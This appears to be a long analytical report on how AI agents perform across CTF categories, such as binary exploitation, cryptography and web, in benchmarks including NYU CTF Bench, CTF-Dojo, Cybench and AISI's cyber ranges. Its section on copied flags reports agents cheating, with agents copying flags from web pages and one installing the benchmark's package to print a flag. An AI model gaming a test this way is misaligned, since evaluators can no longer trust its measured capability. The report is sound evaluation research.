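| Cryptography | 9/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 |
| Binary exploitation | 7/11 | 8/11 | 4/11 |
| Miscellaneous | 5/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Web | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forensics | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |

Most of the increase comes from the choice of challenges. Shao, Rani and colleagues chose the CTFTiny challenges by counting how many of 12 earlier D-CIPHER and CRAKEN configurations had solved each one, aiming for a range from hard to very easy. The best of those configurations solved fewer than a quarter of the challenges in the full benchmark. With the same harness, GPT-4.1 scored 40% on CTFTiny and 13.5% on all 200 challenges.

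Choosing challenges this way also hides differences between categories. If agents could solve only a few pwn challenges, and those were the most likely to be selected, pwn would look about as easy as the other categories. Gemini's 8 out of 11 in pwn therefore suggests that it can do some binary exploitation, but not that the category had stopped being hard.

### Copied flags and live competitions

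CSAW's old challenges and many of their solutions have been online for years. To see what an agent would do with access to them, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web-search tool and told it to begin by researching the type of challenge, as human players do. The average solve rate across the three models rose from 12.6% to 24.1% (from 68 to 130 solves out of a possible 540).

The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from a web page or code repository, and in the other eight it followed a published write-up. One agent working on a rev challenge installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed. The number of cases is close to the number of extra solves, so cheating could account for most or all of the improvement.

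All three models have training data that extends past 2023, the year of the newest NYU challenges, so they could have learned solutions in training even if they can't search the web. Lee and colleagues therefore entered the agents, without web search, in five competitions in July and August 2025, before solutions to the challenges had been published. The average solve rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the NYU challenges, and every combination of model and harness did worse on the live challenges. The best one, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, fell from 19.4% to 9.7%. At SekaiCTF it ranked 651st among the 1,054 teams that solved at least one challenge, and the other five combinations solved none there.

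The drop could mean that the agents had memorized NYU solutions, or that the live challenges were harder. Lee and colleagues compared the events using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, assigns from participation and community votes. They found averages of 32 for the NYU events and 40 for the live ones, which they consider broadly comparable. But the live events were somewhat harder by this measure, and an event's weight is a poor guide to the difficulty of an individual challenge.

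Lee and colleagues also tried to isolate memorization by prompting the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. With this prompt, D-CIPHER's solves on the NYU challenges fell from 26 to 17 with GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 with Gemini, for a combined drop from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take this as a sign that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

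That reading is plausible, but the test is weak. A model cannot ignore what it has memorized on request, so it may still have relied on some recall despite the instruction. An agent that takes the prompt literally might also avoid using ordinary knowledge of ciphers and file formats, which it needs for an honest solution. The drop of 14 solves is also small enough that chance may have contributed.

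Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and say they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. They also do not report the live results or the prompt test by category, which makes it harder to compare categories. Public solutions might have helped with some kinds of challenge more than others, and the ranking in their table could partly reflect that.

### Binary exploitation in CTF-Dojo

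CTF-Dojo has enough challenges to answer some of the questions that NYU CTF Bench leaves open. Zhuo and colleagues built it to produce training data for cybersecurity agents. It contains 658 challenges, 163 of them in pwn. They come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025 and were taken from an archive at Arizona State University.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested on the whole set. A separate exercise collected successful attempts by two open models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3. These two made up to 12 attempts per challenge between them, with hints from a matching write-up where one existed. The last column of the table counts the challenges that at least one of the two solved.

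| Category | Challenges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no hints | 95% interval | Either open model, some hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 21 | 13 (62%) | 41–79% | 8 (38%) |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 40 (47%) | 37–58% | 36 (42%) |
| Forensics | 38 | 16 (42%) | 28–58% | 17 (45%) |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 51 (41%) | 33–50% | 52 (42%) |
| Cryptography | 228 | 94 (41%) | 35–48% | 141 (62%) |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 24 (15%) | 10–21% | 20 (12%) |

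NYU CTF Bench gives strong evidence that the models are weak at pwn. Claude's interval for pwn lies entirely below its interval for every other category. The two open models failed 143 of the 163 pwn challenges in every attempt, although repeated attempts and hints helped them in other categories. In cryptography, DeepSeek alone solved 37% of the challenges without hints, and the two models' combined attempts, including those with hints, solved 62%. The corresponding figures for pwn were both 12%.

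Agents regularly did better at reverse engineering than at cryptography on the NYU challenges, but not in CTF-Dojo. There, Claude solved 41% in both categories, and the open models did much better in cryptography. The NYU gap probably came more from CSAW's puzzles than from a difference between the two skills. Agents weren't unusually weak at forensics in CTF-Dojo either. Claude did best in web, which agrees with the common belief, but the sample is small and the open models did no better in web than in most other categories.

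Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the pwn failures. A language model wrote the setup files for each challenge, and an automatic test checked only that the server started and answered. Zhuo and colleagues tested a tenth of the challenges by hand. When they varied setup details between attempts, such as port numbers and file locations, DeepSeek solved 217 challenges instead of 156 in four attempts. They think this is partly because a new setup sometimes avoided an error in the old one. Such errors could affect pwn especially, because an attack often depends on the exact software libraries that the server runs. Faulty setups are a less convincing explanation for the whole gap, since web challenges need working servers too.

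The paper also lists which of the two open models solved each challenge, but that list is unreliable. All 20 pwn solves are in competitions whose names start with a digit or the letter A, and solves in the other categories form similar alphabetical blocks, a pattern that real attempts are unlikely to produce. The category totals match the paper's overall count of 274 solved challenges, but the list can't be used to tell which kinds of pwn challenge the agents solved.

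## Professional challenges in Cybench and the time they take people

In CTF-Dojo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse at binary exploitation than at any other category. The model may have lacked the skill, or those challenges may have been longer than the others. Cybench is better suited to separating these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues published a first-solve time for each of its 40 tasks, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

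Cybench takes its tasks from four competitions with professional-level challenges: 17 from HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse in 2024, 12 from SekaiCTF in 2022 and 2023, nine from GlacierCTF in 2023 and two from HKCert, a government-run competition in Hong Kong. The researchers wrote a solution script for every task to confirm that it worked, and they closed two loopholes that had let agents reach a flag without attacking the target.

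Each solve time is measured from when the challenge opens. For SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF, Zhang and colleagues worked out the times from automatic announcements on Discord. HackTheBox had no such record, so the researchers used the earliest solve among the eight teams that finished every challenge. The two HKCert times are estimates based on messages that the organisers posted by hand.

First-solve time is a rough measure of difficulty because it includes any time the first team to solve a challenge had already spent on others. It also depends on who entered. HackTheBox drew 4,493 teams and GlacierCTF 831, and a larger field will probably produce a faster first solve of the same challenge.

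The table groups the 40 tasks by category. The last column counts the tasks that at least one of eight models solved in 2024.

| Category | Tasks | Shortest first-solve time | Median first-solve time | Tasks of 11 minutes or less | Solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 4 | 4 min | 9 min | 3 | 2 (50%) |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | 2 min | 33 min | 2 | 2 (33%) |
| Cryptography | 16 | 5 min | 63 min | 4 | 3 (19%) |
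| Web | 8 | 6 min | 48 min | 2 | 1 (13%) |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 84 min | 122 min | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Binary exploitation | 2 | 42 min | 59 min | 0 | 0 (0%) |

### The 11-minute ceiling of 2024

Each model had one attempt at each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks (17.5%) and GPT-4o solved five. None of the others solved more than four. Together, the models solved eight different tasks, each of which took the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. No model solved any of the 29 tasks that took the fastest team longer than that.

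Even the short tasks were hard for most models. Zhang and colleagues' task-by-task results show 31 successes in 88 attempts at these tasks, although the researchers write that most attempts succeeded. One forensics task, which involved an email file, took people four minutes, but all eight models failed it.

Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task with each of four harness designs, including one with an interactive terminal and one with web search. Whatever the harness, neither model solved a task that took people longer than 11 minutes.

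Hints helped in a separate test, in which Zhang and colleagues split each task into a series of questions that led towards the flag, such as which file contained the flaw. GPT-4o then solved the 52-minute web task with the three one-time codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the interactive terminal, solved a task in the miscellaneous category that had taken people just over two hours.

Later in 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes ran a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100 turns per attempt instead of 15. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 26.5% on average and solved, without hints, a task with a first-solve time of 75 minutes. The only Cybench task with that time is a pwn task, so the longest task that agents had solved unaided was in the category they are supposedly worst at.

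### How length can look like a category weakness

The 2024 models scored 50% in forensics and 0% in pwn. This gap may partly reflect task length rather than skill, since three of the four forensics tasks were short and neither of the pwn tasks was.

The number of tasks solved in each category is close to what would be expected from task length alone. Between them, the models solved eight of the 11 short tasks, or 73%. If they had solved short tasks at that rate in every category and never solved a longer one, the expected number of solves would be 2.9 in cryptography (the actual number was 3), 2.2 in forensics (2), 1.5 in web (1), 1.5 in reverse engineering (2), and zero in the other two categories (0).

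The 2024 scores give no reason to think that agents had a particular problem with pwn. The two pwn tasks took people 42 and 75 minutes, and the models also failed every task of that length in the other categories. This doesn't prove the categories are equally hard for agents, because the numbers are tiny and the 11-minute cutoff comes from the same results it is supposed to explain.

Differences in task length can also produce a large gap between categories in a much bigger benchmark. In an invented example, an agent solves 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones in every category. The benchmark has 50 web tasks (40 short and 10 long) and 50 pwn tasks (10 short and 40 long). The agent therefore solves 34 web tasks and 16 pwn tasks.

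In web, the agent solves 32 of 40 short tasks and 2 of 10 long ones, for a total of 34 out of 50, or 68%. In pwn, it solves 8 of 10 short tasks and 8 of 40 long ones, for a total of 16 out of 50, or 32%. A chart of these totals would show the agent doing more than twice as well in web, but only because web has more short tasks. In both categories, the agent solves 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones.

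Comparing tasks of similar length would expose the problem, but Cybench is too small for this because it has no short pwn tasks and only two longer ones.

Whether to correct for length depends on the question. The uncorrected 32% is the right figure for judging whether an agent will solve a typical pwn challenge. If pwn challenges usually take longer, that is part of what makes the category hard. The correction helps explain the failures and predict future results. If length is the main cause of the failures, general progress on long tasks should close most of the gap without a separate breakthrough in memory corruption.

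### Near-perfect scores in 2026

Scores on Cybench rose slowly at first. The best model on a 2025 Princeton leaderboard, o3-mini, solved 25% of the tasks. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on a 35-task subset that it no longer separates the best models.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran eight models on 39 of the tasks, with three attempts at each. The table leaves out one model, which had a much lower budget. The other seven had a cap of $2.10 per attempt, and their failure counts are calculated from the success rates.

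| Model | Success rate | Failed attempts out of 117 | Failures classed as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 24 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 28 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 40 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | 117 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed only when they refused the task or a safety filter stopped them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse, though those may have been easier than the rest. Ranking categories by these models' scores would mainly show which kinds of task trigger refusals.

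The failures of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model that never refused, are more informative. The budget limit probably caused some of them. When Kassianik and colleagues counted only the solves that cost $0.80 or less, its success rate was 76.1%, about ten percentage points lower than with the full $2.10 budget.

As with the picoCTF sets, a category ranking means little once a model solves nearly every task, even if it never refuses. Cybench has only two pwn tasks, so an agent that failed just those would score 0% in pwn and 100% in every other category, while one that failed only two cryptography tasks would still score 88% in cryptography. Using a subset makes this worse, because leaving out five tasks could remove a whole category. The high scores still show that the best models can solve many kinds of professional-level challenges, including some that took the fastest human teams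 several hours.

### Cyber time horizons

With Cybench nearly solved, evaluators have turned to measuring how long a task a model can complete. They give the model tasks with known human times and fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A common choice is the logistic curve:

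ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and the evaluator fits a and b to the results. At 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80%, the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b were 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

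AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons at an 80% success rate and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and the other human times are expert estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

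How much better is hard to determine, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Without failures on the longest tasks, a curve can't show where a model starts to fail.

Independent researchers have found similar rates of progress. In June 2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* reported that the 50% horizon, the time people need for tasks that models solve half the time, was doubling about every five months across five benchmarks. The best models at the time had a horizon of only six minutes. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, acknowledges that this study gave models a single attempt per task.

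A newer study by Lyptus Research involved ten professional security experts. It found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

AISI's suite includes reverse engineering and web exploitation, among other skills, but the institute reports one horizon for the whole suite, so its results can't show directly whether one category lags behind another. If the time challenges take people were all that mattered, a category whose challenges take four times as long would trail by two doublings, or a little over nine months at AISI's February rate. Models would look weak in that category for most of a year and then improve quickly. That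 pattern fits Macaulay and colleagues' account of binary exploitation, but it would also appear if models had a real difficulty with memory corruption and later overcame it.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. The overall horizon can grow steadily even when progress varies a lot between individual tasks, and possibly between categories.

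### Larger token budgets

A low budget cap hurts performance most on long tasks, so it can exaggerate differences between categories. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using AISI's results on 71 CTF tasks. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The harness indicated whether the agent had solved the task, so the agent could continue after submitting a wrong flag.

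AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Large budgets are still fairly affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10, compared with the $3 cap in *CTFusion*, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

The token budget affects time horizons even more. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had earlier reported that the longest task in its suite was 12 hours. For another recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, which is within the range of the tasks.

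Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the growth trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Tests with a low token cap therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

AISI's figures also show that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grow with the human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. In the invented example above, an evaluator could set a token cap that was more than high enough for nearly all the web tasks but too low for most of the pwn tasks. Raising the cap would then narrow the gap between the categories even though the model hadn't changed.

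To find out how often this happens, an evaluator would have to plot the solve rate against the budget separately for each category. If the pwn rate kept rising after the web rate levelled off, the cap would be part of the explanation. If both levelled off and the pwn rate stayed lower, a lack of skill would be more likely. AISI's published curves combine all the categories.

The Lyptus study also found that the token budget had a large effect. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the researchers reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens, and its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that increase may come from luck, because the model got a second chance at the tasks it had failed but did not have to repeat the ones it had solved.

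For still longer tasks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into or take over in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's later testing, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. An attack on a network can require several CTF skills at once, so a range has no separate score for web or pwn.

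The institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result as 12 out of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals like those that ruined Sol's score on Cybench probably don't explain its failure here.

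## Anthropic's five-category test suite

From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic reported separate results for web, cryptography, pwn, reverse engineering and network challenges, whereas AISI combines all its narrow cyber tasks into one time horizon. In a network challenge, the agent explores a simulated network and breaks into several machines. None of the public benchmarks covered so far has a category for this.

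Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks, lists 58 challenges. Some are private challenges that Anthropic developed with outside experts, including Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The others are public challenges from Cybench. Anthropic doesn't say how many come from each source, but Cybench has 32 tasks in the categories the two sets share. If Anthropic kept Cybench's category labels, at most 16 of the 22 cryptography challenges, 6 of the 8 reverse-engineering challenges and 2 of the 9 pwn challenges are public.

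The models worked in Kali Linux with a code editor, several terminal sessions and standard tools such as Ghidra. Anthropic watched for refusals and found none that lowered the scores. The scores are pass@30.

A model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds once in 30 attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 5% of its attempts has a 79% chance of getting credit. In one web challenge, the agent had to make a site leak a file inside a PDF and then extract the flag. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 succeeded in well over half its attempts and Sonnet 4 only rarely, but a single success in 30 would have earned Sonnet 4 the same credit. Failing all 30 attempts is more informative, because the 95% interval for the model's success rate then only goes up to 11%.

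### The SOLVE score

Anthropic grades difficulty with SOLVE, a scoring system described in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*. Someone who knows the solution answers questions about the challenge, and formulas turn the answers into four ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings cover how hard the code is to analyze, how complicated the vulnerability is, how hard a working exploit is to build, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs.

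The overall score is close to the highest of the four ratings. A challenge rated 2, 2, 8 and 3 would score near 8, although its average is below 4. This makes sense for CTF challenges, because a solver who fails at any step doesn't get the flag. But two challenges with the same score can be hard for unrelated reasons, such as difficult mathematics in one and a well-protected program in the other.

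Scores below 4 count as easy, 4 to 6.9 as medium, 7 to 8.9 as hard, and 9 or more as expert. Anthropic estimates that an easy challenge takes one person less than an hour and a half, a medium one up to four hours, and a hard one longer. It calls these estimates very rough, and they are not comparable to Cybench's first-solve times.

Irregular checked SOLVE against human results on 16 challenges from the Australian competition DownUnderCTF 2023. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% in first-solve time, with both measures on a logarithmic scale. Each human measure explained 88% of the variation in the other, so SOLVE did nearly as well as anyone could expect. The sample is small, though, and comes from a single event.

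SOLVE is less reliable for two of Anthropic's five categories because the published version isn't designed for reverse-engineering challenges or network simulations. In the DownUnderCTF comparison, Irregular gave reverse-engineering challenges a vulnerability rating of zero, which sometimes produced odd scores. Anthropic doesn't explain how it graded its own challenges in these two categories.

### Results by difficulty in May 2025

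Each cell shows the result for Opus 4 first and Sonnet 4 second.

| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11/11, 10/11 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0/2, 0/2 | 12/15, 11/15 |
| Binary exploitation | 4/5, 3/5 | 1/2, 0/2 | 0/2, 0/2 | 5/9, 3/9 |
| Reverse engineering | 3/5, 3/5 | 0/2, 0/2 | 1/1, 0/1 | 4/8, 3/8 |
| Network | 1/1, 1/1 | 1/3, 0/3 | none | 2/4, 1/4 |
| Cryptography | 4/7, 4/7 | 2/6, 1/6 | 2/9, 2/9 | 8/22, 7/22 |
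| Total | 23/29, 21/29 | 5/15, 2/15 | 3/14, 2/14 | 31/58, 25/58 |

Opus 4 solved 80% of the web challenges and 36% of the cryptography ones. About half of that gap comes from the web challenges being easier, since 11 of the 15 are rated easy, compared with 7 of the 22 in cryptography. If Opus 4 had solved challenges in every category at its overall rate for each difficulty level, it would have solved 65% in web and 43% in cryptography.

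The other half of the gap comes mostly from the easy challenges. Opus 4 solved all 11 in web but only four of seven in cryptography, and Sonnet 4's results were almost the same. If chance decided which three of those 18 challenges Opus 4 failed, all three would be in cryptography about 4% of the time. With ten pairs of categories to compare, one gap of this size isn't strong evidence of a real difference. It does support the belief that agents are good at web challenges, but not that they are good at cryptography.

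Anthropic considers web exploitation more forgiving than other kinds, because an attacker can test locally and failed attempts have few consequences. Irregular's examples suggest that careful reading also helps. In one, a site identified visitors by a number from 0 to 999, which an attacker could guess. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never noticed this and tried unrelated attacks. Sonnet 4 sometimes found the weakness after working through a list of common ones, while Opus 4 found it by studying the source code.

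Opus 4 showed no particular weakness in pwn. It solved five of the nine challenges, which is what its overall solve rates at each difficulty would predict. It solved four reverse-engineering challenges, where those rates would predict about five. It solved the only hard challenge in that category but failed both medium ones, which is another reason to be careful with the category's difficulty grades.

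The models failed most or all of the hard challenges in almost every category. Neither model solved a hard challenge in web or pwn, but each category has only two, so this is weak evidence. Cryptography has nine, and both models failed seven of them.

### Nine months of progress

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* uses a different format, so its results can't be added to the same table. It reports 23 private challenges separately from Cybench and charts the average success rate of single attempts. Sonnet 4.5 was the best Claude model to date in every category. It gained most on medium and hard challenges, especially in cryptography, but stayed near zero on expert ones, a difficulty level missing from the May list. According to Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, the model failed most of the hard challenges. It sometimes listed several possible solutions,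 including correct ones, but never tried them.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 returned to pass@30, but it shows the number of solved challenges only in charts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states the numbers again but does not split them by difficulty.

| Category | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 95% interval for Opus 4.6 |
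|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 12/15 (80%) | 13/13 (100%) | 77–100% |
| Reverse engineering | 4/8 (50%) | 6/6 (100%) | 61–100% |
| Network | 2/4 (50%) | 5/5 (100%) | 57–100% |
| Cryptography | 8/22 (36%) | 16/18 (89%) | 67–97% |
| Binary exploitation | 5/9 (56%) | 5/7 (71%) | 36–92% |
| Total | 31/58 (53%) | 45/49 (92%) | 81–97% |

Cryptography rose the most and pwn the least, which left pwn in last place. The intervals overlap heavily, so this ranking could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reports the same counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same month.

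The change in the number of challenges also makes the trend uncertain. If Anthropic dropped two of the original nine pwn challenges, Opus 4 could have solved three to five of the remaining seven, so the pwn solve rate rose by at most 29 percentage points and possibly not at all. By the same reasoning, the cryptography solve rate rose by 44 to 67 points, so it improved even under the least favorable assumption.

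It isn't clear when the set shrank. Irregular reports the same 31 and 25 solves for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as Anthropic does, but out of 48 challenges, so Opus 4 scores 65% instead of 53%. The four smaller category sizes from 2026 and the original four network challenges add up to 48, so Irregular may already have been using the smaller set. But it gives Opus 4's web score as 80%, which matches 12 out of 15, not 12 out of 13.

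Anthropic reuses text between system cards. The Opus 4.6 card still describes 15 web challenges above a chart that covers 13. In November 2025, Anthropic credited Opus 4.5 with the first unassisted solve of a network challenge by a Claude model, in the same words it had used in May. The chart captions are probably more reliable than the surrounding text.

### Private challenges and self-testing

Anthropic's private challenges have no published solutions, unlike those in NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. But Anthropic mixed private and public challenges in its category counts, so only part of each score has this advantage. In cryptography and reverse engineering, that part may be less than half.

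Given 30 attempts at each Cybench task that Anthropic ran, Opus 4.6 solved every task at least once, so the four challenges it failed, two in cryptography and two in pwn, must all be private. Anthropic and Irregular designed the private challenges to be much harder than public ones, which may fully explain this pattern. Published solutions could also have helped the model solve the Cybench tasks, and the counts can't separate the two causes.

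Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 Cybench tasks, so Opus 4's lead of six in the combined suite probably comes mostly from private challenges. Better recall of published solutions is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

Outsiders can't inspect the private challenges, check whether they work or judge whether those chosen for a category are typical of it. They also have to trust Anthropic to keep the challenges out of its training data. Irregular's involvement is some reassurance, but Irregular helped build the suite and works with Anthropic, so its results are not an independent replication.

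In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Cybench grading had counted some correct submissions as failures. The suite's category counts include Cybench tasks, so some of the earlier scores may be too low.

### Tests on real software

Sonnet 4.6 was apparently the last model for which Anthropic published category results. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated nearly all of the company's CTF-style tests and that tests on real software were more informative. One replacement is CyberGym, in which the model receives a description of a known vulnerability in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

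Another replacement uses Firefox 147 and is much closer to pwn. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. It must identify which of the underlying bugs would give an attacker control, then build an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic runs five trials for each group. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

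Before Anthropic made exploiting the Firefox bugs a formal test, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The same model solved five of the seven pwn challenges in the CTF suite, partly because it had 30 attempts at each. But if its success rate on Firefox was, say, one in 150, 30 attempts would produce at least one success only 18% of the time. A good pwn score in the suite was therefore a poor guide to whether the model could exploit a real browser.

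Mythos Preview exploited the bugs reliably, but almost every success used the same two. The 250 trials therefore provide far less evidence than 250 separate challenges would. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one.

Models were weak at memory corruption in the harder Firefox test in early 2026, but they improved sharply within months. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, cites Anthropic's figures for complete exploits in that test: 9% of trials for Claude Opus 4.8, 52% for Claude Opus 5 and 88% for Claude Mythos 5.

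Anthropic also has a test based on OSS-Fuzz that scores finding a bug separately from exploiting it. Pwn scores can't separate the two because they give no partial credit. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds bugs at nearly the rate of Mythos 5 but is well behind in exploiting them. Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. If that is right, weakness in exploitation can reflect a developer's training choices as well as the difficulty of the skill.

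The time allowed also affects how models compare. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on two further tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic highlights those two tests along with OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. None of the four gives a separate score for web, cryptography or reverse engineering.

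OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published a comparable series. OpenAI has grouped its CTF results by competition level, such as high-school or professional, which shows how performance varies with difficulty but not with category. Google described its safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro only briefly and withheld many of the results, as thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*. This makes it hard to tell whether the large rise in cryptography and the smaller one in pwn are specific to Claude models.

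## Web challenges with no published solutions

Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 13 web challenges in Anthropic's suite. In tests made up entirely of web challenges, agents solve about nine in ten on some and fewer than one in four on others. They do well when they get the address of a small application with a single flaw, but still do badly when they have to find many flaws in a real application or carry one attack through several stages.

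### Thirty challenges from XBOW

XBOW, a company that builds AI security testers, has released 104 web challenges without official solutions. For *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) took 30 of them, covering 14 classes of flaw, and solved each by hand so they could tell how far an agent had got. The agents received only a web address, not the source code. They could run commands and Python scripts for up to 50 steps but had no browser.

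Bouchari and colleagues built three harnesses and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which isn't designed for security work. In the simplest harness, a single agent does everything. The second adds an evaluator, which scores each proposed action and can send it back for another try. The third also has a planner, which first explores the site and identifies the likely flaw.

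| Model and harness | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Solved in all three runs | Average cost per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single agent | 9/30 | not reported | not reported | $1.43 |
| GPT-5, single agent | 19/30 | 45/90 (50%) | 12 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5, with evaluator | 19/30 | 50/90 (56%) | 14 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5, with planner and evaluator | 19/30 | 53/90 (59%) | 16 | $0.59 |
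| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 19/30 | 19/30 (63%) | one run only | $1.26 |

The four scores of 19 aren't directly comparable because the GPT-5 harnesses had three runs at each challenge and Claude Code had one. Claude Code was slightly ahead per run, though it used a different model and cost twice as much as the planner version. Adding an evaluator and a planner made GPT-5 more consistent but didn't increase the number of challenges it solved.

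Successful runs took about 11 steps on average, so the 50-step limit probably wasn't the main problem. The records show agents leaving useful leads to try unrelated ones. In one run, the single agent discovered at step 9 that the site would show it other customers' orders. It then made several irrelevant guesses before returning to the orders, and found the flag at step 22.

The planner version and Claude Code succeeded and failed in the same classes. The nine classes they could solve contain 19 challenges:

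- insecure direct object references, where a site hands over any record whose number the visitor asks for (4)
- path traversal, where a visitor reads files outside the permitted folder (4)
- insecure design (3)
- broken cryptography (2)
- XML external entities, where an uploaded document makes the server read its own files (2)
- one challenge each in login tokens, NoSQL injection, secure shell and server-side request forgery, where the attacker gets the server to send requests on their behalf

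The other 11 challenges fall into five classes, and Bouchari and colleagues give different reasons for the failures. Three are cross-site scripting challenges, in which the attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser. The planner recognized the flaw every time, but according to the paper the agents needed a browser to exploit it. Three more involve command injection, where the attacker's input reaches the server's command line, and one involves blind SQL injection, where input reaches the database but the site never displays the result. These attacks take many dependent steps, and the agents lost track of them.

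Three business-logic challenges require abusing a site's workflow, but the agents kept looking for technical bugs. The last challenge requires exploiting a race condition by sending requests at almost the same time. The purpose-built harnesses could only do one thing at a time, and Claude Code did not identify timing as a factor.

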